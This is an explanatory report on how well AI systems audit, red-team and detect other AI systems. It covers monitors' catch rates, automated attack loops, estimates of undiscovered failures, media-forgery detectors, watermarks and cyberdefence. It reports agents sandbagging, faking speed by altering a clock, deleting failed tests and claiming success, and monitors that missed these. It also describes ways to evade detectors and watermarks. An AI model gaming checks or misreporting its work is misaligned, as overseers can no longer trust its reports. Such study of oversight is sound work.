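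The sandbagging result probably overstates the auditors' ability, because METR had to create the cases artificially. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model edit the written reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The model states its plan openly in many of the resulting records, and the auditors still missed about a fifth of them. METR's monitors did worse when they could not see the reasoning. A model that sandbagged without writing down its intention might look exactly like a less capable model, and METR warns against relying on this kind of monitoring to catch it.

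The 103 reward-hacking cases, which METR collected, are more natural because nobody had told the model to cheat. METR found them by looking for odd scores, searching for keywords and using some AI classification, and people then confirmed each one. But any cheat that all of these methods missed is absent from the test. If the auditors tend to miss the same kinds of cheats, their measured catch rate will be higher than their true one.

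Auditors can also miss cheating that is easy for a person to see. METR describes an agent that had to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock, so the program appeared to take a thousandth of the time. The agent labelled this a "performance trick" in its code. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as monitor, gave the record a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

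Hall and Thompson have left for later work the question of whether auditors are more lenient towards models from their own company. METR's records are not well suited to answering this for sandbagging, because all the cases in which a model was instructed to sandbag came from a Claude model. Without sandbagging by other companies' models for comparison, nobody can tell whether a Claude monitor that misses these cases is favouring a model from its own company or is just a weak monitor. METR found that Claude monitors performed rather poorly, but suspected that its standard prompt did not suit them.

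### What 5% means at scale

A false-alarm rate of 5% can produce many false alarms, because it applies to all the good records, which usually far outnumber the bad ones. Zhang's study gives an idea of how common serious misconduct is in ordinary use. The AI judge found severe cases of agents weakening checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of about 5,000 public coding sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

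Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month and 2% of them contain serious misconduct. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad sessions and raises false alarms on 5% of the good ones would give these results:

| | Bad sessions | Good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |

Three out of four flags are false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the month's 6,500 flags will take nearly 1,100 hours, or more than six people working full time. The auditor will still miss 400 bad sessions. The proportion of false alarms rises as misconduct becomes rarer. The judge found severe misconduct in 0.1% or less of the sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. At 0.1%, the auditor would flag 80 bad sessions and 4,995 good ones.

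METR used the 5% rate because it was roughly what its staff had time to follow up during an evaluation. A company with less time could raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more misconduct. Hall and Thompson therefore do not think the auditors they tested are a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but they consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

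Such an estimate is possible because the company can correct for errors whose rates it knows:

share of sessions that are bad = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.5% of sessions, so the estimate is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. The company does not need to know which flags are false. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were actually 6% and the company still assumed 5%, it would estimate that about 3.3% of sessions were bad.

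Correlated failure distorts the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the auditor catches 80% of the misconduct in a test set but only 40% of what the company's own agents do, because it shares their blind spots. It will flag 5.7% of sessions, and the company will conclude that fewer than 1% are bad when the true figure is still 2%. The flagged sessions would not reveal the mistake, but the company could find it by having people read a random sample of the sessions the auditor passed. In 1,000 of these, they should expect to find about 4 bad ones if the auditor catches 80% of misconduct, and about 13 if it catches 40%.

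## AI models that search for failures in AI models

The auditors in Hall and Thompson's study could judge only what an agent had already done. Automated red-teaming tries to provoke failures before a model's release, usually in a loop:

1. A writer model produces test inputs, such as questions for a chatbot.
2. The target model responds.
3. A judge model decides whether each response is a failure.
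4. The results guide the writer's next round, and the developer may train the target to resist whatever worked.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at DeepMind. Versions of a single model, Gopher, wrote half a million questions, answered them, and judged the replies. The judge marked 3.7% of the replies, 18,444 in total, as offensive. In the same year, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* released 38,961 attacks by human red teamers, which is large for a human-written set but less than a tenth of the number Gopher wrote.

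The leading laboratories now use such loops routinely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the agent in its web browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. OpenAI's attacking model can try a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the draft. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed. Constantin reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) that the company had used another in-house attacking model to harden GPT-5.6.

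In Anthropic's version, Petri, an "auditor" model plays the users and tools in an invented scenario while the target model responds, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. Anthropic also ran a larger internal audit of Mythos Preview. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, reports that this audit had 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote, so people still decide much of what the auditor looks for.

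### Searches that repeat what works

Perez and colleagues also trained the writer by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. The search was mostly finding one failure repeatedly, but someone who only counted failures would think it had become ten times better.

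*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how an attacker model's attacks became less varied during training. Each of three runs updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times, and rewarded the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much the eight differed in meaning and wording. By the end, the attackers kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety. Their first attempts succeeded on at most 4% of the requests before training and on 58% to 85% after it. One family of ideas accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% late in training.

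Part of the loss of variety arises because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike on Tava's measure. After a correction for length, the attackers kept about 70% of their variety. The runs also ended differently. One drew 79% of its late successes from a single family of ideas, while another spread them over four. Several separately trained attackers might therefore produce more varied attacks than one attacker trained for longer.

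### Judges that share the target's mistakes

A failure enters the results only if the writer provokes it and the judge recognises it. Perez and colleagues warned that biases learned in training limit both models. Using one model for two roles makes this worse in some cases but not all. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with GPT-4.1 as both target and judge. This arrangement can work because a disguised request may trick a model into giving an answer that the same model would recognise as harmful if asked directly. The best attackers succeeded about 90% of the time, according to a separate judge.

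This kind of search works much less well when the target and the judge have learned the same falsehood, for example that two medicines are safe together when they are not. The judge then approves the target's bad advice, and the model writing the questions gets no reward for that question. It learns to ask about something else, so the search moves away from the failures that the target and judge share.

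Judges also raise false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of replies are harmful, only about one in seven flagged replies is harmful.

A model that writes test prompts can learn to exploit such errors. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans, which its classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic. No person who tried the same task got a reply rated above 50%. The paper presents this as a sign of how strong automated search is, but the prompt-writing model may partly have learned what triggers the classifier.

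Anthropic has tested whether its judge models favour Claude. According to *Section 4b*, part of the same outside summary, telling Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the score by less than 0.2 points out of ten. However, a judge that shows no favouritism can still miss the same problems as the model it is judging.

### Fixes that cover only what the search found

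If a search finds only a narrow range of attacks, training the target model on them can leave it less protected against other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other, then tried other attacks on the defender. The attacks' success rate fell by three quarters on one standard test, from 18.8% to 4.7%, but by about two fifths on a collection of attacks in a different style, from 39.3% to 24.0%.

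Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. An earlier method by other researchers brought the same model down to 10.3% on the second collection, so a weakness this large is not inevitable.

There is also evidence that repairs can work on cases other than the ones that prompted them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known kinds of failure, such as deception. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test that the agents had not used and in Petri audits, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But somebody had already named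 and measured all ten kinds. A repair for deception may work on new forms of deception but not on a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for.

### Human and automated red teams

Automated attackers usually outperform people on tasks with a fixed goal. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared success rates on each challenge and found that automation did better on most of them. People sometimes did better where a challenge needed creative reasoning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that such comparisons are hard to make fair. Human entrants range from experts to beginners, so their average result understates what a skilled attacker could do, and a machine may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person.

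A success rate also doesn't show whether people and AI models find the same failures, and some evidence suggests they find different ones. In the Gopher experiment, 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the AI-written ones, which suggests that the AI more often found innocent-looking questions that led to failures. OpenAI says its AI attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports.

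Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automated attackers outperform people only within a list of harms that people have drawn up. They can search the list more thoroughly, but they cannot detect that an entry is missing. To illustrate this, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to a 2024 Llama model in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated requests.

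The exact numbers deserve little weight, because a small model from the same company as the target judged the answers and no native speaker checked them. But the experiment fits the argument. AI models did the translating, answering and judging, and the failures were found because a person had decided to test beyond English. A language model could suggest testing in Yoruba if someone asked it what the list had left out. Gaikwad accepts that the claim would fail if an attacker confined to an English-centred list found such harms as often as native evaluators do.

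In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red teamers said they had high hopes for automated help but did not rely on the available tools. The study also found that red teams seldom drew on research about users, so human teams can look for a narrow range of failures too.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Suppose two red teams test the same chatbot. One finds 60 failures, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are on both lists. Capture–recapture uses the overlap to estimate the total number of failures. Biologists use it to count fish by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

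The second team found 30 of the first team's 60 failures, or half. If it found half of all the others too, its 50 failures are half of the total, so the total is 100:

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

The teams have found 80 different failures between them (60 + 50 − 30), which leaves about 20 to find.

This reasoning holds only if the searches are independent, which they won't be if the two teams use similar models. If the chatbot really has 300 failures, independent searches of this size would have about 10 in common. The next table shows what happens as the teams become more alike, while each still finds as many failures as before.

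| Failures on both lists | Different failures found | Estimated total | Estimated number left | Actual number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 90 | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 220 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 240 |

When the searchers are more alike, they find fewer of the chatbot's failures, which makes it look safer. In the third row, the correlation between the two searches is only about 0.45, well within the range that researchers have found for language models' errors on test questions. Overlap with outside attackers is useful because the developer finds the failures those attackers would find, but overlap between two red teams is mostly duplicated work.

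Unrelated teams can also find too many of the same failures, because some failures are easier to find than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved the same effect for separately written programs. Software engineers encountered it when they used capture–recapture on faults that inspectors had found in documents and code. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because its assumptions do not fully hold. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

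A developer cannot tell from two lists alone that the searches depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviews the use of the method to count patients, recommends at least three sources for this reason. Suppose a third team, whose members speak other languages, finds 45 failures in the chatbot, and only 12 of them are among the 80 already known. The estimate becomes 80 × 45 / 12, or 300. A third team much like the first two would probably have produced more overlap and made the developer more confident.

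A developer with only one search can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 20 kinds each appear exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 2%. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to ordinary software testing, but only to errors within the testing tool's own search space. If the model writing the tests keeps reusing a few ideas, it will soon stop finding new kinds of failure, and the estimate will fall towards zero even if the target has other failures.

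*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by drawing tests from real use instead of having a model write them. The method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which a developer can check after every test, stopping when it is low enough. The researchers tried it on 5,001 real coding-agent sessions with 538 kinds of failure. A developer who wanted to be 95% confident that the chance was below 10% had to examine 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheap, imperfect AI labeller with spot checks cut the number of trustworthy labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

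Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of a trustworthy spot check, because if a labeller always missed one kind of failure, that kind would seem not to exist. In their own trial, GPT-5.6 Sol provided the labels that stood in for the truth, and it read only the sessions that an earlier AI judge had scored poorly. Any kind of failure that either model always missed is therefore absent from the 538.

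### Making the searches less alike

One remedy is to reward the model that writes the attacks for novelty. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, describes a way to reward attacks that differ from earlier attempts. It is hard to decide what counts as different. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep a model's choice of words unpredictable. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They concluded that the reward must be for new strategies, because a model can keep rewording one idea.

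Even then, the writer explores only the differences that somebody has chosen to measure. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its coverage kept growing as it generated more tests, but it measured that coverage against its own list of risks and strategies. A reward for novelty can also go wrong if the judge is poor, because a new way of fooling the judge counts as novel. The search that turned up the reply about cats used a reward for novelty.

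Developers can also vary the models. *Petri*, an outside summary of how Anthropic used the tool of that name on Mythos Preview, lists auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The most successful attacker is not always the best one to add. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a test on ordinary software, GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often than a Gemini model but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Models from different companies share many errors, so using another company's model does not guarantee a different search. Developers can check by counting how many new failures the added model finds.

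People from outside the developer's circle can add whole categories of harm to the search. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced a Microsoft programme that brings in universities and regional experts. A small outside group may do more good by adding to the list of harms than by writing attacks, since an automated system can then generate thousands of tests for each new harm.

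Real incidents are valuable because neither the writer nor the judge chose them. OpenAI feeds real attackers' techniques back into its loop. Material from real use can also make tests more realistic, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code, its realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, although the targets' rate of cheating did not change significantly. But reported incidents are a biased sample. Gaikwad notes that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so harm to people whom reporters do not reach may never enter the loop.

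Incidents can serve as another list for capture–recapture. If the red teams know of 80 failures, but only 8 of the first 30 that users report are among them, the teams missed the other 22, far more than the developer would have expected from the overlap between the teams' lists. The developer would have to count blocked attempts to trigger failures it has already fixed. Those failures no longer cause incidents, so leaving them out would make the red teams look worse than they were.

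## Detecting text, images and voices made by AI

A detector misses when it accepts an AI-made fake as genuine, and it raises a false alarm when it attributes genuine work, such as a student's own essay, to AI. How a detector works partly determines whether it benefits from resembling the generator (the model that made the fake).

### Two kinds of detector

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) divides text detectors into two main kinds. The first is a classifier trained on human writing and the output of known generators. Detectors of AI-made images and voices usually work this way too. The second kind needs few or no examples, because it uses a language model to score how predictable a text is.

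A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The average improbability of the words that actually appear is the text's log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of each word)

AI-written text usually scores low, because language models tend to produce words that other language models also rate as probable. People use improbable words more often.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) improved on this by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Small changes to a passage written by a model usually make it less probable according to that model, while changes to a person's passage may make it more or less probable. On fake news from a 20-billion-parameter model, the method gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human one 95% of the time (an AUROC of 0.95), compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this kind.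 However, the standard version needs the generator's own probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT.

Unusual requests also confuse simple scoring. A few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist will contain improbable words whoever writes them. Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for this with two closely related language models:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

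Cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other, at the same points in the text. It therefore estimates how improbable a machine's words would be in that context. A passage about a capybara by GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human writing. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.90 under which text counts as AI-written. In the 2024 tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and flagged only 0.01% of human ones.

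### Grover and its own fake news

The best-known case of using a generator to detect its own output is Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained several models to tell its articles from real ones, using 5,000 examples of its writing. The detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the others.

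Size explains part of this gap, because the largest Grover was several times larger than the other models. But a medium-sized Grover was right about 91% of the time on articles by a generator of its own size, compared with 79% for BERT and 77% for GPT-2 models of about the same size.

Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover did best because it could recognize which words had been excluded during generation. To keep an article coherent, a generator often ignores the least likely words at each step. Suppose it chooses only among the words that make up the top 96% of the probability. If a person's choices followed the model's probabilities without this cutoff, their first 100 words would all fall within that range less than 2% of the time (0.96^100). A detector built from the same model has the cutoff in the same place, but a different model may have it elsewhere. Familiarity with its own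 style can therefore help a model detect generated text, even though it can also make an AI judge too generous.

A detector related to the generator still needed enough AI-written articles to learn from. With only a few articles by the largest Grover, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles by a smaller Grover raised accuracy to around 78%.

Later work weakened the case for matching the detector to the generator. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) notes that other researchers had found that Grover and GPT-2 could not detect fake reviews accurately. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues found that it was not critical for a detector to share training data with the generator. A model with 125 million parameters scored 0.81 at detecting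 ChatGPT's text, while one with six billion scored 0.45, worse than guessing. These models scored how predictable the text was and were not trained as classifiers, so the findings do not directly contradict the Grover result.

Binoculars only needs its two models to be more like the generator than like a person, which is plausible while language models learn from much the same text. This advantage would shrink if models began to write more like people, and theorists generally agree that nobody could detect a perfect imitation of human language.

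### Generators that the detector has not met

A trained classifier may learn the quirks of particular generators instead of something common to all AI output. Four recent tests show how much this can matter:

- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how much AI text an open model from the company Pangram caught, with and without texts from a collection that its developers had used in training.
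- *SciFigDetect* (2026) covers AI-made scientific figures. Its researchers trained a detector called Effort on figures by one generator, Nano Banana, then tested it on figures by a GPT model.
- *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) includes results for a detector called B-Free on 33 image generators, old and new.
- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

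| Detector | Measure | Familiar or older material | New or more realistic material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's open model | AI text caught | 89.9% | 72.5% |
| Effort | Accuracy | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| B-Free | Accuracy | 98.9% (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 72.1% (GPT-Image-2) |
| PE-518, an image classifier | Average of accuracy on fakes and on genuine images | 95.0% | 60.6% |

Text classifiers also perform much better on some new generators than on others, as *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. A newer method, *READER* (2026), beat other detectors by 5 to 35 percentage points on text from generators absent from its training, so some of the loss in performance on new generators is avoidable.

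Voice detectors have the same problem. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that their AUROC fell by about 50% when researchers switched from earlier tests to fakes that people had actually encountered in 2024. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar drop when a detector was tested on eight speech generators that were not in its training data.

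*Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tested four detectors on a system that generates a voice from a photograph of someone's face. The detectors failed at first. Retraining quickly improved their results on this system but often made them worse at detecting other unfamiliar generators.

Some detectors have done well in recent tests. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a voice detector trained on very varied data, had an error rate of about 1.5% across 14 test sets, at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. In a contest on fake background sounds, *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), two baseline systems had error rates of about 20% on one unfamiliar generator, but even mid-ranking entries stayed below 4%. Varied training helps, but detectors with low error rates on current test sets may still do worse on future generators.

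Some apparent failures also come from a badly placed threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that recalibration raised Effort's average accuracy on eight generators from 91.4% to 96.6%. But a badly placed threshold can't explain the results on circulating images, because all ten image classifiers that Yu and colleagues tested had also become worse at ranking fakes above genuine photographs, and moving the threshold does not change that ranking.

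### Edits, compression and deliberate evasion

A forger may need to change only a small part of a genuine photograph. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which somebody removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems tested accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions.

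Ordinary compression can remove the fine traces that image detectors rely on, or add misleading ones. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three open detectors into one system. It scored an AUROC of 0.99 on 2,000 pictures of faces, but did no better than guessing on 80 screenshots. They then found that every genuine face they checked had one compression setting and every AI-made face had another. The detectors may therefore have relied partly on compression differences, which taking a screenshot would erase. However, 80 screenshots are too few to show how much of the drop this explains.

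Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies in which paraphrasing AI-written text was an effective way to evade detection. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged only 34% of texts that people had written together with a language model, while Pangram's open model flagged 94%.

A forger with a copy of a detector can use it to guide the production of fakes. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), Cao, Tu and colleagues used a detector's scores to steer an image generator towards realistic pictures that were hard for the detector to classify. They did this to make better training examples, but a forger could do the same and publish the pictures. The more similar the forger's copy is to the detector in use, the more reliably a fake that gets past the copy will also get past that detector. A forger without a copy could submit version after version to a public detection service until one passed.

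### Do detectors miss the same fakes?

AI detectors often miss the same fakes, though not always. If the 24 systems in the test by Yu and colleagues had failed independently at their measured rates, at least three quarters of them would have accepted the same fake about 12% of the time. The actual figure was 37%. The ten image classifiers all missed the same 94 of the 600 fakes, about four times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

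Different kinds of system caught some of these missed fakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94. Such models can use knowledge of events as well as visual traces. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the blaze. B-Free, which looks only at the image, caught 33% of the fakes that Gemini missed (79 of roughly 240) and 36% of all fakes, so these two systems failed almost independently. However, Gemini may have done better partly because the images were in its training data, and general-purpose models did much worse when cropping removed captions and visible marks.

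In one large test of text detectors, Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses of Binoculars and those of Pangram's open model. Each missed about 28% of the AI texts. By the formula for two checkers, both would miss about 13% of the texts, compared with 8% if their misses were independent. The correlation between Pangram's open model and its commercial detector was 0.43, so buying a second product from the same company would add less than using one from a different company.

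Their false alarms, by contrast, overlapped about as often as chance would predict. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, which presumably contained almost no AI text, Binoculars and the open model both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between two detectors that a text is AI-written is therefore much better evidence than one detector's verdict, though agreement that a person wrote it adds less than it seems to.

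Junade Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested a rule based on agreement between detection methods on 200 AI-made images and 200 genuine ones. Flagging an image if any of five methods detected AI caught 98% of the fakes but also flagged 28% of the genuine images. Requiring two methods to agree caught 91.5% of the fakes and reduced false alarms to 2%. But the genuine images were old Flickr photographs and the fakes came from the social network X, so some detectors may have been picking up differences between the sites.

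Detectors can also fail together. Singh and colleagues built a system that included three versions of one detector, all of which prepared images in the same way. When that step failed on a single-pixel image, all three returned no result. Another detector also failed, and the only working detector rated the image as almost certainly genuine. The combined system still reported a 99.85% chance that the image was AI-made, because nobody had trained it to handle missing results. A simple rule requiring results from detectors of at least two different designs would have prevented this.

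### What false alarms cost honest writers

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and AI wrote 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 72% of the AI-written essays, as Pangram's open model did in one test of fully AI-written English text. Visokay and colleagues set that model's threshold to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages. The next table shows what each rate would mean for the students.

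| | 1% false alarms | 4.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 720 | 720 |
| Honest essays flagged | 90 | 405 |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 11% | 36% |

If AI wrote only 100 of the essays, 86% of the flagged ones would be written by students at the higher false-alarm rate. Website templates seem to have triggered many of the false alarms, so the rate for essays could well be lower. But the example shows why a university needs to measure the false-alarm rate on its own students' work.

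The risk of a false accusation also grows with each essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of being falsely accused at least once. The errors may not be independent, because a detector that reacts to someone's style will tend to flag that person repeatedly. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of the essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test.

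Better detectors greatly reduce this harm. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. At that rate, the university would wrongly flag about one of its 9,000 honest essays. Even so, a flag is a poor reason to punish a student without other evidence, such as earlier drafts.

### Watermarks and signed records

Instead of judging how something looks or sounds, a checker can look for evidence that someone attached when making it. This evidence does not fade as generators become more realistic. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues explain the two main methods:

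- A watermark is a slight change to the content itself, which people can't easily notice but a decoder can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID works this way.
- A signed provenance record states who made a file, how, and what edits followed. The open standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A digital signature protects the record, so anyone who alters it breaks the signature.

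A valid record shows that the signer vouches for the file's history, but it does not prove that a picture is truthful, since a dishonest signer can attach a false account.

OpenAI now adds SynthID marks to its images, and Ali tested them on the same 400 images. OpenAI's tool found no marks in the genuine photographs. It found marks in only 36 of the 200 AI-made images, because OpenAI was still introducing the system. None of the AI-made images posted before 25 April 2026 had a mark, but 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. Some of the other 19 may have been made before that day. None of the 400 images still had a C2PA record, because X removes these records when users upload files.

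A missing mark is weak evidence that something is genuine. The maker may have used a model whose owner adds no mark, or a screenshot or crop may have removed the mark. Text is especially difficult because, as Young and colleagues note, every text watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works less well on short passages.

A missing signature does not show that a file is fake, because most genuine photographs have no signed record. People confronted with a genuine recording can exploit this doubt by claiming that AI made it. Attackers can also manipulate marks to make authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content appear authentic, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, an attacker might add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime to discredit it. An offline camera needs protected hardware to provide a high-confidence record, because its owner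 may otherwise be able to tamper with the signing.

Young and colleagues recommend combining signed records with watermarks. If a website strips the signed record, a checker can use an identification number in the watermark to find a stored copy. They also advise extra safeguards before companies release watermark detectors to the public, since attackers could use them to test altered files until the mark disappeared.

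Watermarks and provenance records can also fail together. A website that strips provenance records removes them whichever generator made the file. Since OpenAI and Google both use the SynthID watermark, a technique for removing it from one company's images might also work on the other's. Detectors that judge by appearance fail for different reasons, so using both kinds of check can still help.

### The EU's marking duties

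Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Bristows, the duty applied immediately to systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, as must those that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

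A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have judged the code adequate. It generally asks providers for several layers of marking, which makes sense because a single layer can easily be lost. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

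The duties should make marks much more common in the output of large companies, which would help against careless or casual deception. They will do less against a determined forger, who can remove the marks or use a model that never adds them. The European Commission expects to update the code periodically as marking and detection methods change.

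## AI in the defence of computer systems

In cyberdefence, AI now searches code for vulnerabilities, writes fixes, monitors networks for intruders and reconstructs what they did. It may also change the systems it protects, whereas a forgery detector only gives a verdict.

In July, the language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts revealed the attack by connecting several of them. Hugging Face then ran AI agents over the full log of the attack. The agents rebuilt the timeline, worked out which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports 17,600 actions, most of which failed, so a person reading the log would have spent most of the time on dead ends.

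Even with AI, someone still needed to respond. The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts in May:

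| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported vulnerabilities that had been fixed doubled between the two dates, the number still waiting for a fix tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

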